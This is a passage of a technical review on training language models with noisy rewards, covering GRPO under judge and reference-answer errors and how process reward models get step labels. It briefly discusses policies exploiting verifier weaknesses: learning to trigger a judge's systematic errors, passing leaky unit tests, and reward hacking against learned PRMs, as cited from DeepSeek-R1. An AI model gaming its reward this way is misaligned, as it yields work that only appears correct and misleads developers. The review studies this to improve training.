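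In RLTHF, people check a few of the labels with the strongest agreement, fewer than 0.1% of all pairs. For the 10,000 programs, that would be fewer than ten reviews. If 5% of those labels were wrong, people reviewing ten of them would still find no mistakes about 60% of the time. The check can reveal that the AI labeller has misunderstood the task, but it will often miss a smaller systematic error.

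Random reviews give these mistakes the same chance of discovery as any others. Suppose all the judges confidently pass the same 300 wrong programs. If the developer reserves 50 of the 200 reviews for a random sample, the sample has a 78% chance of including at least one of these programs, though it would usually miss much rarer exploits. After finding one, the developer can look for similar programs among those that passed and send them to the experts.

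## Reinforcement learning from noisy outcome rewards

Training on the fixed set of 10,000 programs includes every wrong label in the set. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers, so a wrong label matters only if the policy produces the answer that label rewards.

### Active and inactive noise

Yang and colleagues used this fact to divide wrong labels into two kinds. Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 15, but the answer key lists 12. If the policy never answers 12, every attempt earns zero reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. They call this label inactive, and it only wastes computation. If the policy sometimes answers 12, those attempts get a positive advantage and correct ones get a negative advantage. They call this label active because it trains the policy to give the wrong answer.

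One experiment compared two kinds of wrong reference answer, inactive and active, by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 problems. Inactive references were strings that the model was unlikely to write, and active ones were wrong answers it had just written. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. With 10% of the references wrong, training raised the average to 44.5% if they were inactive and 38.2% if they were active. With 90% wrong, which left only 80 correct references, the average still rose to 36.2% if the wrong ones were inactive, but fell to 21.7% if they were active.

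### What GRPO learns from random errors

An AI judge has no answer key, and may wrongly pass or fail any answer. Rad and colleagues worked out what GRPO learns when such errors are random. For one prompt, let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and let the judge have true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$. The average reward $m$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are

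$$m = pt + (1-p)f = f + Jp, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}.$$

After GRPO's standardization, the average advantages of correct and wrong answers in a large group are

$$\frac{t-m}{\sigma} = \frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{f-m}{\sigma} = -\frac{Jp}{\sigma},$$

and the gap between them is $J/\sigma$. For the example judge and a policy that is right 60% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.47. Correct answers get an average advantage of +0.51 and wrong ones −0.76, so the gap is 1.27. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.04.

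In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong one, the share of correct answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d\tau} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $\eta$ the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, $p$ rises toward 1 however noisy the judge is. If $J$ is zero, $p$ stays the same on average, and if $J$ is negative, it falls toward zero. Progress also stops when $p$ is zero, so GRPO cannot teach a correct answer that the policy never writes. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive $J$ changes the rate of learning but not its "fate".

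They estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the computation needed. (Their printed equation for the ratio of speeds has $1/J$ where this example requires $J$.) The formula implies a larger slowdown late in training. With the example judge, learning runs at 62% of full speed when the policy is right 60% of the time, but at 19% when it is right 99% of the time. With a perfect verifier, $\sigma$ shrinks as failures become rare, which gives more weight to the few that remain. The example judge still marks one correct answer in ten wrong, so its $\sigma$ never falls below 0.3.

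With a KL penalty, noise also changes the policy that training converges to. A lower $J$ leaves this policy closer to the reference policy, and longer training can't correct that.

### Testing the threshold

Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped unit-test verdicts, scored eight answers per problem, and used no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training.

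| $J$ | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed at zero and collapsed below zero. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show whether noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones. The model collapsed much faster than the formula implies, since the signal at $J = -0.1$ is far weaker than at $J = 0.3$. Rad and colleagues suggest that very long answers may have contributed, because the software cut them off and gave them no reward.

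The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 differ because they have different values of $\sigma$. At the model's starting accuracy, a judge whose only error is failing some correct answers passes about 4% of all answers, so $\sigma$ is 0.19 and the gap in advantage is 1.56. A judge whose only error is passing some wrong answers passes 74%, so $\sigma$ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. In groups of eight, many of which contain no passing answers, the two gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60. By the same calculation, the two kinds of error are equally harmful on problems that the policy solves half the time, and failing correct answers does more harm on easier problems.

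This may explain a conflicting result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, where false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives when two small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That result fits the formula if the models solved most of those problems. In the same experiments, the accuracy gap between noisy and clean rewards persisted even with many more answers per prompt. However, once groups of answers are reasonably large, enlarging them barely changes the average gap in advantage, so running more training steps would test the prediction more directly.

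The effect of errors also depends on whether they fall on single answers or whole groups. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2. A likely reason is that in many groups, the answers all pass or all fail. Flipping every verdict in such a group leaves all advantages at zero, but flipping only one creates a large, unwarranted advantage.

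Rad and colleagues' formula assumes that the judge passes every kind of wrong answer at the same rate, which was true in their experiment because the flips were random. If the only wrong programs the judge passes are those with long, confident comments, $J$ is still 0.6, but those programs get an advantage of +0.72, compared with an average of +0.51 for correct ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies such systematic errors, which can stall or reverse progress if the policy learns to trigger them.

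### Claims that noise hardly matters

Several studies in 2025 suggested that reasoning models could learn from very poor rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% of rewards flipped, where the average $J$ is zero, it didn't learn. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, which the average $J$ of 0.4 does not predict.

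*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, reported that random rewards improved the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward has a $J$ of zero, so the gain must have come from something other than information in the reward. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

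Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations. GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, may favour habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in code. Alternatively, the model may have seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and that strong models from other families also improve. The question is still open, but Qwen's improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is informative.

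Shao and colleagues had also reported that training on entirely wrong reference answers came within 5 points of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had marked equal expressions as different. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, then compared them with the "wrong" references using software and a GPT-5 judge. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no errors by the judge.

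Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining wrong answers than when trained on correct ones, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the AIME and AMC competitions. Training on the wrong answers worked no better than rewarding any answer in the right format. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. When given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems after training on wrong answers than before training.

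Using random integers as references did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is surprising, because such labels should have almost no effect. One possible reason is that rare lucky matches get a very large advantage. If one answer in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is 3.9, and training makes the reasoning that preceded it more likely.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original queries than when trained on the corrected ones.

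### Why a wrong answer key differs from random noise

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a fixed wrong reference affects one problem in the same way every time. The verifier fails every correct answer to that problem, so $t$ is zero, and it passes the share $f$ of wrong answers that match the reference. On that problem,

$$J = 0 - f = -f.$$

An inactive label therefore has a $J$ of zero, and an active one has a negative $J$. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the answer key lists 12. The policy answers 15 60% of the time, and a third of its wrong answers are 12. Answers of 12 then get an advantage of +2.55 and answers of 15 get −0.39, so more training makes the policy worse on this problem.

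Averaging across problems hides this. If half the problems have such a reference and the rest have correct ones, the verifier passes 50% of correct answers and 17% of wrong ones overall, so the average $J$ is 0.33. Rad and colleagues' formula applies to each prompt separately, and $J$ is −0.33 on half of them. Applying the formula to the average would wrongly predict slower progress toward perfect accuracy.

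The model can still improve on new problems, because it learns methods from correct references that also work elsewhere, while a wrong answer is often specific to its own problem. This would explain why, in Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy at first rose even on mislabelled problems. Wrong answers from the model itself are a harder case, because they may come from faulty reasoning that it uses repeatedly. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the model earned 149% more reward on its own wrong answers than on correct references, since it already tended to write them.

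The dispute is partly about what counts as a small loss. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, and they suggested that training is robust to noise. Zhu and Kang's model lost at least 3 points when 50% of reference answers were wrong, and they called noisy data destructive. The losses are similar in size, though the models and methods differ.

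Other evidence suggests that tolerance for noise depends heavily on the model and task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct references with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of the references made little difference in most settings. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. The models that learned the training set fastest were generally the least robust, probably because they were memorizing it.

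Zhang (2026) emphasizes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that incomplete unit tests also make the same mistakes repeatedly. But a test suite that passes every correct program and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones has a $J$ of $1-f$, which cannot be negative. Its mistakes are less likely to train the policy to avoid correct programs, although it rewards the wrong programs that pass as much as the correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, faulty tests in Zhang's experiment raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

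### Correcting rewards for error rates

If the judge's errors are random, the developer could apply backward correction to each reward, which turns a pass into 1.17 and a fail into −0.5. In GRPO this has no effect. The correction has the form $r' = ar + b$, with $a = 1/J$ and $b = -f/J$. It also multiplies the group's standard deviation by $a$ and moves its mean to $a\bar r + b$, so for a positive $J$,

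$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\bar r+b)}{a\,\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If six of eight answers pass, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.72, but the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73. Using different error rates for each problem wouldn't help, because GRPO standardizes each problem's rewards separately. A constant correction changes the advantages only if $J$ is negative, when it reverses the sign of each one.

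Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed both a backward and a forward correction for GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that they apply both after standardization, so it does not cancel them. The forward correction changes the weight of each answer in the update and requires only the share of correct answers that the verifier fails. It is possible to see why one rate can be enough by giving each passed answer a weight of $1-t$ and each failed one $-t$. The average weights are then

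$$t(1-t)-(1-t)t = 0 \quad\text{for correct answers,}\qquad f(1-t)-(1-f)t = -J \quad\text{for wrong ones.}$$

These weights lower the probability of wrong answers only, which makes correct ones more likely. They equal the raw reward minus a constant, which doesn't change the average direction of an update. If errors are random and $J$ is positive, uncorrected rewards already move the model in the right direction on average. Correction can then change only the size and noisiness of the update, though the size matters when a KL penalty opposes the update.

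The largest reported gain came when errors depended on an answer's format, where forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, forward correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues estimate the error rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects (about 10% of them, according to Gupta and Joshi). A different system that rechecked every rejection gained 2.6 to 2.8 points, but each training step was 6% slower.

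*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a labelled calibration set, much like the developer's 200 reviews, to estimate a reward model's false positive and false negative rates, then corrects for both. The correction raised scores by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Gupta and Joshi note that in the paper's tests with artificial noise, restoring GRPO's usual clipping raised the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points. The unusual training setup may therefore have caused part of the loss that the method repaired.

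Neither method can correct for wrong reference answers, because the average error rates don't show which problems have negative $J$. Zhu and Kang gave Cai and colleagues' forward correction the true noise rates and tested it alongside four other modifications of GRPO. When half the reference answers were wrong, none gained more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct reference answers. On the database queries, models trained with forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected data.

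Correcting the references worked better. It uses trusted labels efficiently because a corrected reference answer gives every later attempt at the problem a more accurate reward, while an expert's verdict on one program applies only to that program. Zhu and Kang trained on their database examples for ten passes, with 16 attempts per example in each pass, so each correction affected about 160 rewards. Repairs can also be selective. In Zhang's study, sampling 16 programs per task predicted where faulty tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half the problem.

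### Replacing suspect references with the majority answer

Yang and colleagues' method, online label refinement, replaces reference answers without asking an expert. In each pass through the data, the policy attempts every problem several times, and the algorithm records the most common answer and its share of the attempts. After about five passes, the algorithm replaces a problem's reference answer with the current majority answer if that answer is also the most frequent one so far and its share has been rising by more than a set threshold. A threshold of 5 percentage points per pass worked best.

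The table shows average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks, first with ordinary GRPO and then with refinement.

| Wrong references | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% → 44.9% | 38.2% → 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% → 44.4% | 37.0% → 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% → 44.9% | 35.5% → 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% → 38.9% | 35.0% → 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% → 37.4% | 21.7% → 25.1% |

Refinement helped in every case, but the individual figures are probably noisy, since the refined model did better with 50% active noise than with 30%. In the run with 50% active noise, more than 90% of the replacement answers were correct. Dropping either condition made the choice of replacements about 20 points less accurate.

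The original reference answers remained useful even when half were wrong. Training only on majority answers gave 36.9% accuracy, while refinement gave 41.9% with active noise and 44.9% with inactive noise. Selecting examples with small losses did worst among the methods for noisy labels, and with 50% active noise it reduced accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all attempts at a problem passed or all failed, so this method keeps problems that provide little training signal.

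Refinement depends on the correct answer becoming the policy's most common one. Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that the policy initially gives the correct answer more often than the wrong reference, which may be false on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. When the policy's most common answer is wrong, refinement keeps a reference that matches it and can replace a correct reference with the wrong answer.

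A developer could use trusted labels to check these cases. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training on majority answers alone eventually collapsed. Adding true labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

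## How process reward models get their step labels

With an outcome reward, GRPO can reinforce a wrong step when the final answer is marked correct. A process reward model (PRM) can penalize that step, but training one requires labels for individual steps. Expert labeling is slow and expensive, so many PRMs are trained on automatically estimated labels.

### What a step score means

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, discuss a solution to a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. In shortened form, it reads:

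1. 10,101 = 3 × 3,367.
2. 3,367 = 7 × 481.
3. 481 is prime.
4. The smallest prime factor is 3 and the largest is 481.
5. The sum is 484.

Step 3 is wrong because 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40.

A step score can mean the probability that the step is correct. This is unclear for step 5, which adds correctly but uses a wrong number. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, avoid the problem by asking only where the first error occurs. If $r_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct, given that the earlier steps are, the probability that the first error is at step $j$ is

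$$P(\text{first error at } j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t.$$

A step's score can also mean the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that predicts this chance a value model. Step 2 is correct no matter which model continues from it, but the chance of reaching the right answer from there may be high for a strong model and low for a weak one.

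Some definitions combine the two meanings. *AutoPRM* (2024) borrows a definition under which a step contains a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect or if the right answer can't be reached without revising that step.

How to combine step scores into a score for a whole solution depends on what the step scores mean. If they are probabilities of correctness, multiplying them gives the probability that every step is correct. Success rates already include the risk of errors in later steps, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on success rates, while the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or AI-judge labels.

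### Labels from people and proof checkers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, which is a low bar for trusted labels.

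Lightman and colleagues do not report a price per label, but they found human labels too expensive for their smaller comparisons and used a large PRM to label steps instead. At $1 each, the 800,000 labels in PRM800K would have cost $800,000, though a labeller already reading a solution can probably judge each step for less. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed people wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly. In a simulation, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as a similar selection rule.

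The standard test of a PRM also uses human labels. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from four mathematics datasets: GSM8K (school level), MATH (competition level), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly Olympiad level). Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution. Up to five experts labeled each one, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% on which fewer than three agreed.

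A model must name the exact step where the first error occurs or conclude that there is none. Its score combines its accuracy on flawed solutions, $a_e$, with its accuracy on fully correct ones, $a_c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e+a_c}.$$

A model that accepts everything scores zero. One that locates 4% of the errors and accepts 95% of the correct solutions scores only 7.7%.

The experts' labels also show that a right final answer is weak evidence of correct steps. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found an error in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

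A computer can check some steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and labels it with the checker's verdict. The translation can introduce errors. In one example the mathematics was sound, but the Lean version named a library theorem in a form the library did not accept, so the step received a negative label.

### Labels from AI judges

An AI judge can read a solution and label every step. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to label the steps of a system that searches for information before answering. Its labels agreed with the research team's on 84% of the steps in a sample of 50 solutions. Agreement with a frontier model's labels, measured separately, varied by type of step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning.

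Repeating the check can make step labels more accurate. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided each step's label. On 788 steps, the voted labels matched the researchers' own 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on the voted labels scored 67.5% on ProcessBench, up from 63.9%. When the judge checked each solution once but was shown the correct final answer, the resulting PRM scored 66.4%. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer biased the judge, which then accepted flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in those that didn't. Voting can remove a judge's random errors, but not a mistake it makes in most of the checks.

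### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps by trial and error instead of using a judge. It keeps a solution up to a given step, has a language model finish it $N$ times, and compares the final answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise.

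Suppose a model continues the prime-factor solution eight times from each step.

| Step | Correct? | Continuations that reach 40 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 10,101 = 3 × 3,367 | yes | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 2. 3,367 = 7 × 481 | yes | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3. 481 is prime | no | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 4. The factors are 3 and 481 | no | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. The sum is 484 | no | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

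Step 3 is wrong, but it gets a positive hard label because in one continuation the model noticed that 481 = 13 × 37 and corrected itself. The labels therefore put the first error at step 4. Step 2 is correct, but its soft label is only 0.25 because the model usually goes on to assume that 481 is prime. Its hard label would also have been wrong if all eight continuations had failed. The chance of that is 10% for a model that succeeds one time in four, and 66% for a weaker model that succeeds one time in twenty.

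If each continuation succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of a positive hard label is

$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

With more continuations, therefore, more correct steps get a positive label, but so do more wrong ones. A wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time gets a positive label 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. This fits the results in *Math-Shepherd*, which compared hard labels with human labels on 160 GSM8K steps. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. Soft labels approach $r$ as $N$ grows, but $r$ measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct.

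Hard labels are less accurate on more difficult problems. Xie and colleagues compared them with human labels on PRM800K's test problems and found that only 61–67% matched, depending on which model wrote the continuations. About 73% of the steps in PRM800K as a whole are correct, so if the test steps are similar, marking every step correct would have matched the human labels more often.

The method also needs a lot of computation, although it is still cheaper than paying people to label the steps. Xie and colleagues' training set has 128,000 solutions with about a million steps in total, so generating eight continuations per step required about 8 million continuations.

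*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a variant that compares the success rate after each step with the rate before it. This avoids penalizing a correct step just because the problem was already hard. People who inspected 450 of the labels corrected 46, or about 10%. They may have missed some errors because they were reviewing existing labels instead of labeling from scratch.

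### The sources compared

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested it on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5% | 31.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0% | 47.3% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 40.1% |
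| AI judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 60.9% | 49.5% | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.5% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 44.3% | 56.5% |

Human labels gave the best average with the least data. Labels from continuations worked well on school problems but poorly on Olympiad problems, where models more often reach right answers through flawed steps. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 3.8% of first errors, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

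An older test gives the opposite ranking. When each PRM chose the best of eight answers to a problem, continuation labels (Qwen's data) gave 65.9% accuracy, AI-judge labels 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. The differences are small, and all three did slightly worse than majority voting, at 66.2%. The test checks only final answers, so a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution that reaches the correct answer.

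### Checking continuations with a judge

An AI judge and the continuation method tend to make different mistakes, because the judge reads each step while the continuation method tries to finish the solution from it. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the solutions for which both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found no error. In the prime-factor example, if the judge caught the false claim at step 3, the filter would drop the solution because the continuation method places the first error at step 4.

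The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. Training on these worked much better than training on all the continuation labels, and about as well as training on all the judge's labels. The team later applied the filter to 3 million solutions and kept half. The PRMs it released use this approach and score 73.5% with 7 billion parameters and 78.3% with 72 billion. The filter alone doesn't explain these scores, since on the smaller dataset it did only about as well as using all the judge's labels.

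Xie and colleagues instead use a language model to repair the labels. The model checks each continuation that reaches the right answer and counts it as a failure if it got there by explicitly revising the step in question. In the example, this reduces step 3's successes from one to zero, so the first negative label correctly moves to step 3. The repair raised the accuracy of hard labels by 1 to 10 points, to at most 71%. It can't fix the label of a correct step whose continuations all fail.

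For those, Xie and colleagues use noise-aware training. They train a PRM on the repaired labels and compare its score for each step, $r_t$, with the label, $y_t$:

$$y_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t-y_t|>\delta\\ y_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They then retrain on the new labels, lowering $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1 over three rounds. For example, a correct step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.8 gets a new label of 0.8.

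On ProcessBench, the average score rose from 30.4% with the original labels to 44.3% with repaired labels and 57.4% after noise-aware training, although the accuracies in the same table imply about 47% for the repaired labels. The PRM's score for the false claim that 481 is prime fell from 89 out of 100 to 43 and then to 36.

Like other pseudo-labels, the new labels can preserve a model's mistakes. If the PRM has learned a systematic mistake from its labels, its scores agree with the wrong labels and the rule doesn't change them. Xie and colleagues argue that few wrong labels remain after the repair, so a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label probably means the label is wrong. But in their own measurements, about 30% of the repaired labels still differed from human ones.

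### Positive labels with few successes

A step can get a positive hard label from one lucky continuation or from many successful ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, using 565,000 solutions to problems with images and 16 continuations per step. They call a positive label unreliable if the step's true success rate is below some threshold. If the threshold is 25% and all success rates are equally likely beforehand, a label based on one success in 16 has a 95% chance of being unreliable. The chance falls to 43% with four successes and 1% with eight.

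They argue that unreliable positives act like flipped labels. In their simplified model, if an ideal PRM gives a step a probability $q$ of being correct and a share $\eta$ of labels are flipped, the average squared size of a training update is proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta.$$

The part that depends on the step shrinks as $\eta$ grows and vanishes at 25%, which leaves only noise.

Requiring more successes for a positive label made the PRM worse. Its score on a human-labelled test fell from 65.1% to 64.3% when a positive label required two successes and to 63.0% when it required three. Correct steps in hard problems also have few successful continuations, so a stricter rule labels them incorrect. Zhang and colleagues also got their best results when one success was enough for a positive label.

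Li and colleagues instead leave the labels alone and choose which solutions to train on. If $p$ is the share of a solution's steps with positive labels and $R$ is the average success rate of those steps, its score is

$$\big(p(1-p)+0.05\big)\,R.$$

The prime-factor solution has three positive labels out of five and an $R$ of 0.33, so it scores 0.10. It would score 0.23 with an $R$ of 0.8. A solution with only positive labels and an $R$ of 0.95 scores 0.05, because it contains no errors to learn from.

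Training on the top-scoring 10% of solutions gave 65.5%, slightly above the full dataset's 65.1%, while a random 10% gave 62.9%. A second model needed the top 25% to match its full-data result. The evidence for harm from steps labelled correct despite low success rates is less direct. The quarter of solutions with the lowest success rates gave better results than a random quarter, probably because it contained more than three times as many steps labelled as wrong.

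### Training without labels or answers

Continuations still require a known final answer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use neither answers nor step labels. They insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error, then read off the probabilities a language model assigns to these signs. Suppose that in the prime-factor solution the model assigns 90% to the plus after step 1, 80% to the plus after step 2, and 60% to the minus after step 3. The score for a first error at step 3 is then $\log(0.9\times0.8\times0.6)$.

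The method scores many solutions in one sequence so that the model can compare them, and it trains a PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint score. Giving every solution the same label could score well simply because the model continues repeated patterns, so Gadetsky and colleagues add a correction. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 chips, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human labels.

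The PRM averaged 48% on ProcessBench, compared with 37% when the same language model scored each solution separately. But it has no outside source of truth, so it can still learn errors that the language model makes consistently.

### What current models score

| Model | Source of step labels | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | none | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | continuations and AI judge | 78.3% |
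| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | continuations and AI judge | 73.5% |
| ScalePRM, 14B | AI judge, 16 votes | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | none | 61.9% |
| Xie and colleagues' PRM, 7B | repaired continuations | 57.4% |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | people | 56.5% |
| Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM, 14B | none | 48% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | continuations | 31.5% |

A general reasoning model from 2024 has the highest score, and newer ones would probably do better. Dedicated PRMs have improved more slowly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the Qwen PRM from January 2025 still did best overall, although the paper's own method beat it on MATH. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low.

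Small differences between models may be due to chance. The Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench has only 241 fully correct solutions, so a model's accuracy on them has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. The labels may also contain mistakes on the hardest problems, and the test leaves out solutions the experts couldn't agree on.

A PRM can also lose points on a benchmark that defines errors differently. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Over three successive checkpoints from one training run, the number of solutions in which one of its models flagged an error too early by ProcessBench's standard rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. According to the paper, the difference in definitions probably explains most of the model's shortfall on ProcessBench,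 but nobody has checked the early flags by hand.

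## Combining step rewards with a trusted outcome reward

Even a good PRM makes mistakes on individual steps, but many mathematics and coding problems have a reliable check of the finished answer. The developer can train on both signals, though some ways of combining them produce a worse policy than the outcome check alone.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoided PRMs when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. General reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels are often poor and manual labeling is too slow to scale. Training against a learned PRM also leads to reward hacking, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process. How easily a policy can exploit a PRM depends partly on how the PRM's scores enter the reward.

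### One case under each rule

Suppose the policy writes a correct answer in 4 steps and a wrong one in 12, and the PRM scores every step 0.8. Let $r$ be the outcome reward (1 or 0), $s_t$ the score of step $t$ and $n$ the number of steps.

| Rule | Reward | Correct, 4 steps | Wrong, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $r$ | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | $r+\sum_t s_t$ | 4.2 | 9.6 |
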